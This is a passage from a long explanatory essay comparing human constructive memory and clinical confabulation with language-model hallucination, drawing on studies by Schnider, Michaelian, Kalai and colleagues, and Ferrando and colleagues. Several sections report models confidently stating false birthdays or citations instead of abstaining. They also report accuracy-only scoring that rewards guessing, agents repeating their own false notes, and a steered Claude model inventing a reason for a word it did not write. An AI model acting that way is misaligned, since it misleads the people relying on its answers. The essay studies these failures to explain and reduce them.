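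A memory rebuilt from a compressed code can also be accurate. In *The active construction of past episodes*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026) simulated a walker who reaches a fork, goes back to check a signpost and then takes the right-hand path home. The program kept only a compressed record that included the two moves. When asked about its first move, it correctly answered that it had gone back to the signpost because it was unsure of the way. The record was enough because it contained what the question required. The researchers then produced memory failures by weakening parts of the system, such as the part that carries information from one episode to the next.

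Compression and Bayesian guessing explain the drift towards the typical well, but they don't easily explain Carpenter and Schacter's results. A brown couch is no more typical than a grey one, and the extra errors appeared only after participants had linked the two scenes. Recombination explains this mistake better. Human memory errors are therefore probably by-products of several processes, and most of the errors in Spens and Burgess's simulations come from compression and learned expectations.

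### New memories that leave the old ones intact

Hoover and colleagues' work on associative memory is relevant to whether a memory system must lose accuracy to produce something new. An ordinary modern Hopfield network can create a new pattern by blending stored ones, but it can then no longer recall the ones it blended. Hoover and colleagues changed the network's rule so that it can keep all its stored patterns and also settle on new ones, which they call emergent memories.

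In such a network, every possible state has an energy, and retrieval moves from the cue downhill to the nearest low point. Their energy is

E(x) = −(1/β) log(ε + Σ max(0, 1 − (β/2)‖x − ξ_μ‖²))

where x is the current state, ξ_μ is a stored pattern, ‖x − ξ_μ‖ is the distance between them and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the energy finite. As before, β is a setting, and here it fixes how far each pattern's influence reaches. Beyond a distance of √(2/β), a pattern has no influence at all. In the usual rule, the influence fades but never quite reaches zero.

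Suppose the network stores two lengths, 10 cm and 16 cm, and β is 1/8, so each influences values up to 4 cm away. The sum in the formula has a peak of 1 at each stored length and a lower peak of 0.875 at 13 cm, where their influences overlap. A peak in the sum is a low point in the energy, so the network has three memories although it stored two. A cue of 11 cm leads to exactly 10 cm, and a cue of 15 cm leads to exactly 16 cm, but any cue between 12 and 14 cm leads to 13 cm.

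Both stored lengths remain perfectly recoverable after the model invents 13 cm, but the new memory takes over some of the cues that would otherwise have led to an old one. For example, a cue of 12.6 cm is closer to 10 than to 16 and would lead to 10 with a shorter reach of 3 cm, but with the longer reach it leads to 13. Whether this makes recall worse depends on how noisy the cues are.

An invented memory doesn't always have a weaker peak than a real one, so peak height can't reliably tell them apart. If the stored lengths are 10 and 15 cm, the invented one is 12.5 cm and its peak is about 1.22, higher than those of the real memories. To identify it as invented, the system would need other information, such as a list of what it had stored.

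Hoover and colleagues also tested the method on pictures, storing 40 small photographs as codes produced by an autoencoder. With a carefully chosen β, all 40 could still be recovered and many new pictures appeared, though a lot of the new ones were blurry. In a similar test with 24 handwritten digits, some of the stored digits were lost.

These systems are tiny, and their creativity is very limited. Every emergent memory is an average of stored patterns that lie close together. Averages of codes look like new pictures mainly because the autoencoder has already learned to turn codes into pictures. Retrieval also fails when a cue is too far from every stored pattern. The result shows that exact memory and novelty can coexist in principle, but not that they can coexist in something as large as a language model.

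Hoover and colleagues suggest that a language model can hallucinate when stored facts interfere with each other and the system settles on a plausible combination that nobody stored. This definition is clear for a network with a known list of stored facts, but a language model has no such list, and they did not test their suggestion on a language model.

Repetition may also affect whether a network reproduces the patterns it was trained on or generates new ones. *In Search of Dispersed Memories* connects associative memory with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Its mathematical model stores particular patterns if they are repeated during training, and can learn the general distribution they come from if each appears only once. The learning rule is the same in both cases. Replay could therefore help a brain remember particular events that happened only once,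 by repeating them.

### Where a language model is similar and where it differs

A language model most resembles the generative network in these models. Both learn the statistics of many examples and use them to produce new ones, and both tend to fill gaps with what is typical. In the 2026 model, the part that represents the cortex is a language model. Spens and Burgess chose to put it there, so the resemblance is weaker evidence. They state that they are not arguing that modern language models mirror the brain.

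An ordinary language model has no counterpart to the fast store. Training changes the weights more when the model predicts a token badly, but it doesn't save the surprising passage anywhere, and attention reaches only the current prompt. Retrieval systems add a lasting store, but it usually holds documents that someone has chosen rather than passages the model predicted badly.

The store is also one of the less certain parts of the model as an account of the brain. *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry* (Ko, Rong, Ramsaran and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on mice that memory circuits in the hippocampus reorganise over time in a way that supports more general memories, so the hippocampus may not keep a faithful record for long. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* argues from simulations that people learning categories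 probably replay imagined, typical examples instead of exact experiences. If both papers are right, human memory is more like a language model than the 2024 version of Spens and Burgess's model implies.

Mistral's answers to questions about the short stories illustrate what a generative network does without a stored event. Spens and Burgess first questioned the model before training it on the stories. Asked what six-year-old Ava wanted to learn to do, it answered that she wanted to learn to ride a bike, although in the story she wanted to learn to swim. But when they asked what had happened to the wife of a man called Eric, it replied that this information was not in the story. After training on the stories, it answered both questions correctly.

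## Patients who confabulate, and how people check where a memory came from

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital because an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery, had burst near the front of her brain. She was convinced that she worked at the hospital, and she repeatedly walked out of her own therapy sessions because she believed she had patients to see.

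Her mistake is far more serious than misremembering "sleep" as part of a word list or putting a brown couch in the wrong room, but it could still have the same cause. If it does, patients like her show ordinary constructive memory in an extreme form. If it doesn't, using the word "confabulation" for language models compares them to a disorder with a different cause from the everyday errors the argument depends on.

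### Provoked and spontaneous confabulations

In 1901, Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dream-like confabulations from confabulations "of embarrassment", which cover a gap in memory. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* describes how Michael Kopelman later revised these terms. Researchers now usually call a confabulation "provoked" if it answers a question and "spontaneous" if it does not.

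*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with memory problems caused by damage to the front of his brain. He correctly says that he is married with four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months instead of 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he says that they are adopted, which is also false. He believes both false answers, and the second is a sensible inference from the first.

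Schnider divides confabulations into four forms. Patients may produce wrong items in a memory test, make false statements in conversation, tell fantastic stories, or act on their false beliefs, as the psychiatrist did. He reports that the first form occurs independently of the other three. Falsely recalling "sleep" after studying a list of related words is an error of the first form, so it probably has at least partly different causes from the psychiatrist's belief that she was at work.

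Most confabulations are ordinary. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reports that fewer than 5% are bizarre and that most draw on the patient's habits or repeated experiences. A 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, said that her illness had begun with a sore throat, she couldn't go to school and her mother had called the doctor. Another patient, MG, was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing. A model's invented citation can similarly deceive a reader who doesn't check it, because it looks like a real one.

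Dalla Barba and La Corte think that these patients mistake something that happened many times for a single event. In an experiment they describe, patients studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients treated the repeated items as if they had seen them once, while other amnesic patients did not. Someone who fills gaps in their memory of yesterday with what usually happens is doing much the same as Bartlett's readers. The content of a confabulation may therefore come from ordinary reconstruction, but a healthy person would usually notice that it could not be right.

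### Why a gap in memory is not enough

Many people with severe amnesia don't confabulate. K.C., for example, reported blankness instead of inventing an answer. Schnider compared patients who acted on false beliefs with equally amnesic patients who did not. The two groups did about equally well on tests of executive functions, the abilities used to plan and control actions. A wish to fill gaps seemed to explain some false answers in conversation but was not associated with acting on false beliefs.

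The patients who acted on their beliefs had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the base of the frontal lobes, or to areas directly connected to it. Schnider argues that this region filters out memories irrelevant to the present, and that without this filter, a memory of going to work feels like a reason to go to work now.

He tested this with a task in which participants watch a long series of pictures and say "yes" whenever one appears for the second time. After a break, they do the task again with the same pictures, and must say "yes" only to pictures that have already appeared in the new run. If a ladder appeared in the first run, it looks familiar when it first appears in the second, but the correct answer is "no".

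Healthy people find this easy. Amnesic patients who didn't confabulate did no worse in later runs than in the first, but the confabulating patients said "yes" to more and more pictures that had not yet appeared in the current run. As individual patients regained the ability to do the task, they also stopped confabulating and acting on false beliefs. This link with recovery is better evidence than the difference between the groups, because it compares each patient with themselves.

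Recordings of healthy people's brain activity suggest that the filter works quickly. When a familiar picture appeared for the first time in the second run, brain activity differed from that for all other pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds. In the first run, activity for new and repeated pictures differed only at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain decides whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognises what the memory is.

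He connects the filter with extinction, in which an animal learns that a signal no longer predicts a reward. He and his colleagues asked amnesic patients to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The patients who confused reality learned the first rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face. The psychiatrist similarly kept leaving to see patients even though she never found any.

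Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch attribute confabulation to faulty monitoring of retrieval. They propose that a person searches memory for an answer and then evaluates what comes up, partly through a "feeling of rightness". In their view, patients who confabulate can no longer evaluate memories properly, so a wrong memory can feel as convincing as a right one. They and their colleagues described confabulating patients who failed both Schnider's task and a test that required them to tell very similar items apart. Schnider replies that the two tests produce different electrical signals in healthy people, though he accepts that both problems may contribute to confabulation in some patients.

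Schnider's account fits the psychiatrist better than it fits Henry. Relatively few patients who make false statements in conversation fail his task. His account is also incomplete for patients who act on their beliefs. Most people with the typical damage never develop lasting confusion about reality, and nearly all who develop it eventually recover. Schnider admits he cannot explain either fact.

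The two sides also disagree about whether confabulation requires a working hippocampus. Dalla Barba and La Corte say it does, citing a review of 79 cases in which none of the patients had hippocampal damage. They argue that patients who have lost both hippocampi entirely have amnesia but don't confabulate. Schnider says that even extensive hippocampal damage doesn't protect against confabulation. One case he cites involved a brain inflammation, which Dalla Barba and La Corte say affected the right hippocampus only mildly. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are right, confabulation requires both a system that can still construct events and a failure to reject the wrong ones. This would fit the finding that most of Hassabis's patients struggled to construct any coherent scene.

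### How healthy people judge where a memory came from

Healthy people face a milder version of the same problem when they wonder whether they locked the door or only thought about it. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that people settle such questions by examining the qualities of the memory. They called this reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined. Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while those of imagined events tend to retain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. Someone who remembers the cold key and a neighbour walking past will probably conclude that they locked the door. People also use general knowledge, for instance to reject a memory of something that could not have happened.

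These cues are not always reliable, because people can imagine an event in vivid sensory detail and remember little of a real one. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* (Michaelian, 2016) discusses experiments in which people imagine a childhood event, such as getting lost in a shopping mall, and later mistake what they imagined for a memory. Michaelian argues that the mistake happens when they later misjudge where the image came from. In his view, imagining the event is not itself an error, because they aren't trying to remember anything at that stage.

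Some evidence links such misjudgements to clinical confabulation. In the brain-imaging study *Distinct roles for lateral and medial rostral prefrontal cortex in source monitoring*, participants who mistook more imagined items for perceived ones showed less activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Damage in and around this area can cause confabulation. But Schnider says standard tests of source memory have failed to distinguish confabulating patients from other amnesic patients. He thinks this is because the tests require slow, deliberate judgement, whereas the filter he proposes works before people can deliberate. An everyday mistake about a memory's source may therefore involve a different process from the one that failed in the psychiatrist.

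Most everyday recall is also more accurate than experiments on false memory might suggest. In *The Truth Is Out There*, Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020) asked younger and older adults to recall real events that the researchers could check, days to years after they happened. Participants forgot a great deal, especially after long delays, but 93% to 95% of the details they reported were correct. Memory researchers and other academics surveyed for the study had expected much lower accuracy.

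This is consistent with the experiments with word lists and linked scenes, which psychologists designed to produce errors. In free recall, people can leave out whatever they are unsure of, so high accuracy may reflect good judgement about what to report as well as good memory. Either way, healthy people usually lose details without replacing them with false ones, which makes them poor examples of a system that makes things up whenever it lacks information.

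### Two definitions of confabulation

Philosophers disagree about what separates a confabulation from an ordinary memory error. Sarah Robins, whose view Michaelian describes and criticises, bases the distinction on whether the person has retained information from the event. A student who wrongly remembers "sleep" being on the word list has retained a good deal about the list and used it to reach that answer, which Robins calls misremembering. In a confabulation, the person has retained nothing from the event they claim to remember, although they may use pieces of other events.

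Michaelian holds that to remember is to imagine one's own past through a reliable process, one that tends to produce accurate results under normal conditions. The process often uses information retained from the event but doesn't have to. On this view, misremembering is an occasional error by a reliable system, while confabulation comes from an unreliable one. His example of confabulation is SD, a man with a severe head injury. Asked what he had done the day before, SD said that he had won a running race and been given a piece of meat, which was put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race.

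SD's answer and a memory that puts the wrong friend at a dinner in Rome both recombine real experiences. But Michaelian attributes SD's error to a malfunction in the system that constructs memories, while the mistake about the friend could come from a system that was working properly. If he is right, clinical confabulation is not a by-product of normal flexibility. He also differs from Schnider, and from Gilboa and Moscovitch, in placing the main fault in how the memory is constructed rather than in how it is checked.

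Michaelian's main objection to Robins is that a confabulation can be true by luck. Suppose SD really had won a race the day before but retained nothing from it. His answer would be right about the race, but he would have reached it in the same unreliable way. Robins's two conditions, accuracy and retention, would put this answer in the same category as relearning, in which someone reads about a forgotten event in a diary and mistakes what they read for a memory. Michaelian separates the two with a third condition, whether the content came from the person's own memory process or from outside.

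In *Remembering the Personal Past*, McCarroll (2020) argues that Michaelian's theory makes it hard to explain forgetting. Someone who has lost every trace of a childhood birthday might still imagine it accurately from photographs and their parents' stories. If reliable imagining is enough for remembering, that person could remember the party, although most people would say that the person had forgotten it. Robins can explain the forgetting as the loss of the information.

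Both accounts concern events in a person's own past, so applying them to a language model stretches them somewhat. The table classifies three statements under each account, assuming that a model's memory of a paper depends on what it learned from its training text.

| The model's statement | Robins | Michaelian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A real paper with a date one year out | Misremembering, if the model retained information about that paper | Misremembering, if the model usually gets such dates right; otherwise confabulation |
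| A paper that does not exist | Confabulation, since the model cannot have retained information about it | Confabulation, if the model's citations are usually wrong; otherwise misremembering |
| A real paper that the model named by luck | In the same category as relearning | Confabulation that happens to be true |

Robins's distinction matches the common intuition that a slightly wrong date is a less serious kind of error than an invented paper. But it is hard to apply, because researchers can't easily tell from a wrong date whether the model retained something about the paper or guessed. Reliability is easier to measure, since researchers can check many answers. The difficulty for Michaelian is deciding which answers to count together. A model may be right about nearly all famous papers and wrong about most obscure ones. If a single process produces both sets of answers, as step 3 claims,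 its overall reliability is a poor guide to whether any particular citation is correct. If researchers count the two groups separately, they need a reason for separating famous papers from obscure ones.

### Do language models keep track of their sources?

In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, Janna de Boer and colleagues (2026) compare these human failures with the errors of language models. Leading questions can mislead both people and models. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, either may answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Similarly, a model asked to explain why vaccines cause autism may accept the false assumption that they do. De Boer and colleagues do not count an error as a confabulation if the model learned it from false training text.

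The comparison with language models is most relevant to source monitoring, because models produce fluent text without a record of where each claim came from. The cues that Johnson and Raye described are also of little use to a model recalling facts from its training. It can describe details such as a cold key or a passing neighbour as fully for an invented event as for a real one. Systems that retrieve documents and cite them partly make up for this, since a reader can check the citation.

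De Boer and colleagues point out several limits to the comparison with patients. A language model has no damaged conscious monitoring system, and its errors come from predicting tokens. They also compare the temperature setting with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, but stress that the resemblance is only functional. One of Schnider's experiments shows how loose it is. Healthy people doing a hard version of his picture task gave more false "yes" responses after taking a drug that raises dopamine than after taking one that blocks it. The drugs apparently changed how well people rejected irrelevant memories, whereas temperature changes how a model chooses its next token and involves no separate check.

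Clinical research also offers less guidance about language models than the shared term "confabulation" suggests. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) notes that most leading models of the disorder came from studies of people's memories of their own lives, and that researchers had studied confabulation about general knowledge less. General knowledge is closer to what a language model learns.

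*The Character of Confabulation* applies Kopelman's distinction to 200 answers that a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, gave to trivia questions. It counts confident, elaborate false answers as spontaneous confabulations and briefer ones as provoked. When the model reasoned before answering, 29% of its answers were spontaneous confabulations by this definition and 37% were provoked. But every answer was a response to a direct question, so none was spontaneous in the way the psychiatrist's trips to see patients were. The categories may be useful for describing a model's style of error, but they don't show that it has anything in common with either group of patients.

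Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether a Claude model could tell where a word had come from, a form of source monitoring, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's side of a conversation, as though the model had written it, and then asked whether it had meant to say the word. The model typically called it an accident. When Lindsey changed the model's internal activity at an earlier point so that it represented the inserted word, the model more often accepted the word as its own and could make up a plausible reason for having said it.

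The change left the visible text the same, so the model seems to have judged the word partly from its earlier internal activity, and not only by whether the word fitted the conversation. This is closer to human source monitoring than de Boer and colleagues' description suggests. However, Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable, and they concern something that happened moments earlier in the same conversation. A model could recognise an inserted word and still be unable to identify whether a citation came from its training text.

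### Agents that rely on their own false notes

The problem becomes more serious when a model writes down a false statement and reads it later. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions to complete a task. The agents used a method called Reflexion, in which the model writes a note about what went wrong after each failed attempt, and the program puts that note into the prompt for the next attempt.

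In one simulated household, an agent was told to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although every new attempt began with the correct instructions. Schnider describes something similar in patients, who may later recall events they had only talked about as if they had lived through them. He thinks that when the filter fails, the brain stores a passing thought as though it referred to reality. But in Michaelian's terms, the agent is more like someone relearning their past from an inaccurate diary they wrote.

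Dixit and colleagues measured how often agents repeated their notes. Their score is the share of notes after the first that are at least 85% similar to an earlier one. If an agent wrote five notes and two of the last four were near-copies, the score would be 0.5. They called an agent's memory of a task frozen if it scored 0.5 or more. This happened on 16 of the 50 household tasks that needed any notes. In those tasks, none of the 121 notes mentioned the right object.

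A rate of exactly zero is surprising because the instructions named the right object every time, and a mistake in matching the notes to the tasks could also produce it. Dixit and colleagues also count any note that omits the object as confabulated, so a note such as "I should have opened the drawer first" would count even if it were true. The notes came from old logs of GPT-3.5-turbo. When the team repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini, a later model that is also now old, all 142 notes named the right object.

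To find out whether the notes caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and deleted the agent's notes before each attempt. The agent completed two tasks on the first attempt. With its notes, it had needed seven attempts for one and eight for the other. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14, which Dixit and colleagues take to mean that those tasks were too hard for it. But they list successful attempts at all 16 tasks in the original logs, some after only two or three tries, and also state that the agent solved none of them. If the list is right, the agent completed several tasks with its supposedly false notes that it could not complete without them. The experiment therefore gives at most two examples of false notes doing harm.

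Dixit and colleagues also tried giving the model better evidence, using a simple program to find the actions that had failed and add them to the prompt before the model wrote its next note. The share of notes that named the right object rose to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The new prompt also restated the task, so the model could have copied the object's name from it, and better diagnosis of the failures may explain little of the improvement in the notes. An agent's note is ordinary text, so a program can compare it with the current instructions before the agent acts on it, whereas the psychiatrist's doctors could not inspect the memory that led her to look for her patients.

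## A language model asked for a fact it does not know

In May 2025, the OpenAI computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and his colleagues asked the large language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain how such answers arise and why they persist.

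Step 4 of the argument attributes a model's false statements to its generative flexibility. A birthday is a good test of this claim because it leaves little room for creativity. Only one of 365 dates is right (leaving out 29 February), and a system without the information could say that it doesn't know. If flexibility is the cause, it has to explain why DeepSeek-V3 named a date instead.

### How training produces a false date

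In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token. This produces a base model. Later rounds, called post-training, turn the base model into a chatbot.

Pretraining minimizes the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the text people actually wrote. If a document states someone's birthday, the penalty is 0.7 for a model that gave the correct date a probability of 1/2, 5.9 for one that gave it 1/365, and infinite for one that gave it zero. A model with no information about the birthday therefore does best by spreading its probability evenly over all the dates. A date drawn at random from that distribution will almost always be wrong, even if every statement in the training text was true.

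Spelling follows recurring patterns, but many facts do not. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the difference with photographs of pets. Given enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it could never learn to work out a pet's birthday from its picture.

Kalai and colleagues made the argument precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the source of the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. They proved that

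error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up. A weather forecaster is calibrated in a similar sense if it rains about as often as predicted. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down.

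If the model has never seen a person's birthday and the text always states the date, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as false. It is then right about every false statement and wrong about every true one, which gives an error rate of 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the error rate when the model writes must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73% to two decimal places.

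### A thousand birthdays

Suppose a base model learns from 1,000 true statements of people's birthdays, drawn at random from everything written on the subject, and 200 of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the sample. If one of the 1,000 statements is removed at random, there is a one-in-five chance that the other 999 don't include that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source therefore has roughly a one-in-five chance of concerning a birthday the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and Kalai and colleagues base their bound on it.

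If people ask about birthdays as often as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern unseen birthdays. The model will guess one in 365 of those correctly, so its overall error rate should be about 0.2 × 364/365, or just under 20%.

The 200 birthdays that appeared once indicate how many other birthdays are missing from the training data. The model's errors are expected on those missing birthdays, not on the 200, which it may have memorised. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 200 people's birthdays appeared once each and another 800 people's appeared ten times each, there would be 8,200 statements, and the expected error rate would be 2.4%.

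The estimate depends on several assumptions. The training text contains no errors, each birthday is random and unrelated to the others, there is only one way to write it, and the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues' full result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of statements that appear once, N is the number of statements and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With 1,000 statements, the third term is about 2.4, so the bound falls far below zero and guarantees nothing. The 20% is then only a reasonable estimate. With a million statements and the same s, a calibrated model must give false answers at least 7.7% of the time, and with 100 million at least 18%.

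Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. The theorem allows for such replies, but a calibrated model gives them only as often as they appear in the training text. They reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which may have little to do with the gaps in the model's.

The theorem explains false birthdays better than it explains invented citations like the one LLaMA-2 produced. Published papers are usually mentioned many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, so few of them should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

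An earlier version of the theory also defined facts in a way that would have made step 4 almost trivially true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 framework, a fact is whatever the source of the training text contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it made a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one, so novelty and hallucination are linked by definition. The 2025 paper avoids this by separating valid statements from errors without requiring that the valid ones have appeared before.

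### How abstention escapes the bound

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and their inequality shows why. Suppose the text gives a person's birthday 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%, and consider a system that always says "I don't know". When used to classify replies as valid or invalid, it accepts "I don't know" and rejects every date, including the right one, so its classification error rate is 0.45. It gives a probability of 1 to a reply that makes up only 0.1 of the text, so δ, the calibration error, is 0.9. There are two valid replies and 364 wrong dates. The lower bound on the system's rate of false answers is therefore 2 × 0.45 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is slightly below zero and consistent with its actual rate of zero.

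A system that says "I don't know" ten times as often as people do predicts text very badly, but a chatbot doesn't need to match how often people claim to know things. A less extreme system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise abstain. It would not be very useful, but it shows that the bound does not apply to every system that answers questions.

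Post-training makes some models less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after further training. Poor calibration does not guarantee fewer false answers, because a model can also be miscalibrated by being overconfident.

### Why a chatbot would still guess

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing Kalai's birthday at random therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even though the guess has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

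Penalizing wrong answers changes when a model should answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L from answering. It should answer only if p is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Under right-or-wrong scoring, which has no penalty, its expected score is 0.6 and it should answer.

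OpenAI compares two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, o4-mini would score −201 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −56, both below the zero that a system would score by always abstaining.

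Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy scores would discourage developers from reducing false answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models. They then added a simple check in which each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the system abstained. The table gives the results when the questions did not mention how answers would be scored. The figures for wrong answers and abstentions come from subtracting rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point.

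| Model | Check | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| | Yes | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | No | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| | Yes | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | No | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| | Yes | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37% | 30% | 33% |
| | Yes | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed between a third and slightly over two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave it out.

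The researchers then stated the scoring in each question. With a penalty of 1, the check improved every model's score. The models also abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment shows that scoring models on accuracy puts one way of reducing false answers at a disadvantage. It doesn't show that developers have rejected such methods for this reason, or that training for accuracy made these models guess. Researchers could test whether it did by training two copies of a model the same way, except that only one loses points for wrong answers.

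Rates for models released in 2026 are harder to interpret. The website Live in the Future lists "hallucination rates" from a test called AA-Omniscience: 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. It also reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the 86% cannot be a share of all questions. If it is the share of the remaining 43% that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to about 37% of all questions and abstained on about 6%. The site divides 86 by 57 to claim about 1.5 false answers for every correct one, but with 57% correct, the ratio could not exceed about 0.75. Judging by these figures, leading models still differ a great deal in how readily they guess. All three developers have since announced newer models.

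### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if something inside it indicates when it doesn't know a fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed each as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that are each active for only a small part of the text.

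Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature. The same happened with the film *12 Angry Men* and the made-up *20 Angry Men*. The best of these features distinguished known from unknown names across all four kinds of name, so they seem to represent something more general than knowledge of basketball or films.

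The researchers next changed the features' activity while a chat version of the model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. It invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature.

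This is good causal evidence, because changing the features changed the refusals. But the interventions were forceful, adding about twice as much activity as is normally present at that point in the model. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before it had been trained to refuse, and suggest that chat training made use of a distinction the model already had. If so, a base model can produce a false birthday even though its internal activity marks the name as unfamiliar, because pretraining doesn't train it to withhold an answer when it doesn't recognize a name. The signal also doesn't reliably affect what the model says about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned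 towards "yes".

Anthropic researchers found something similar in a larger commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal steps behind its answers and identified circuits that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines to answer unfamiliar questions by default, and circuits for known names override the refusal, sometimes when they shouldn't.

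The override explains how a model that can abstain may still invent an answer. A reader's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact. Kalai's birthday could be a similar case. His name appears on many papers, so it was probably common in DeepSeek-V3's training data, but nobody has reported looking for these circuits in that model.

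The check therefore fails because it tests whether the model recognises a person, which is a useful clue to whether it knows their birthday but doesn't guarantee that it does. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that came closer to tracking uncertainty about the answer itself. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, the feature's activity would distinguish them about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The feature is useful, but a system that relied on it alone would still let through many false answers and withhold many true ones.

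### Facts that are present but hard to retrieve

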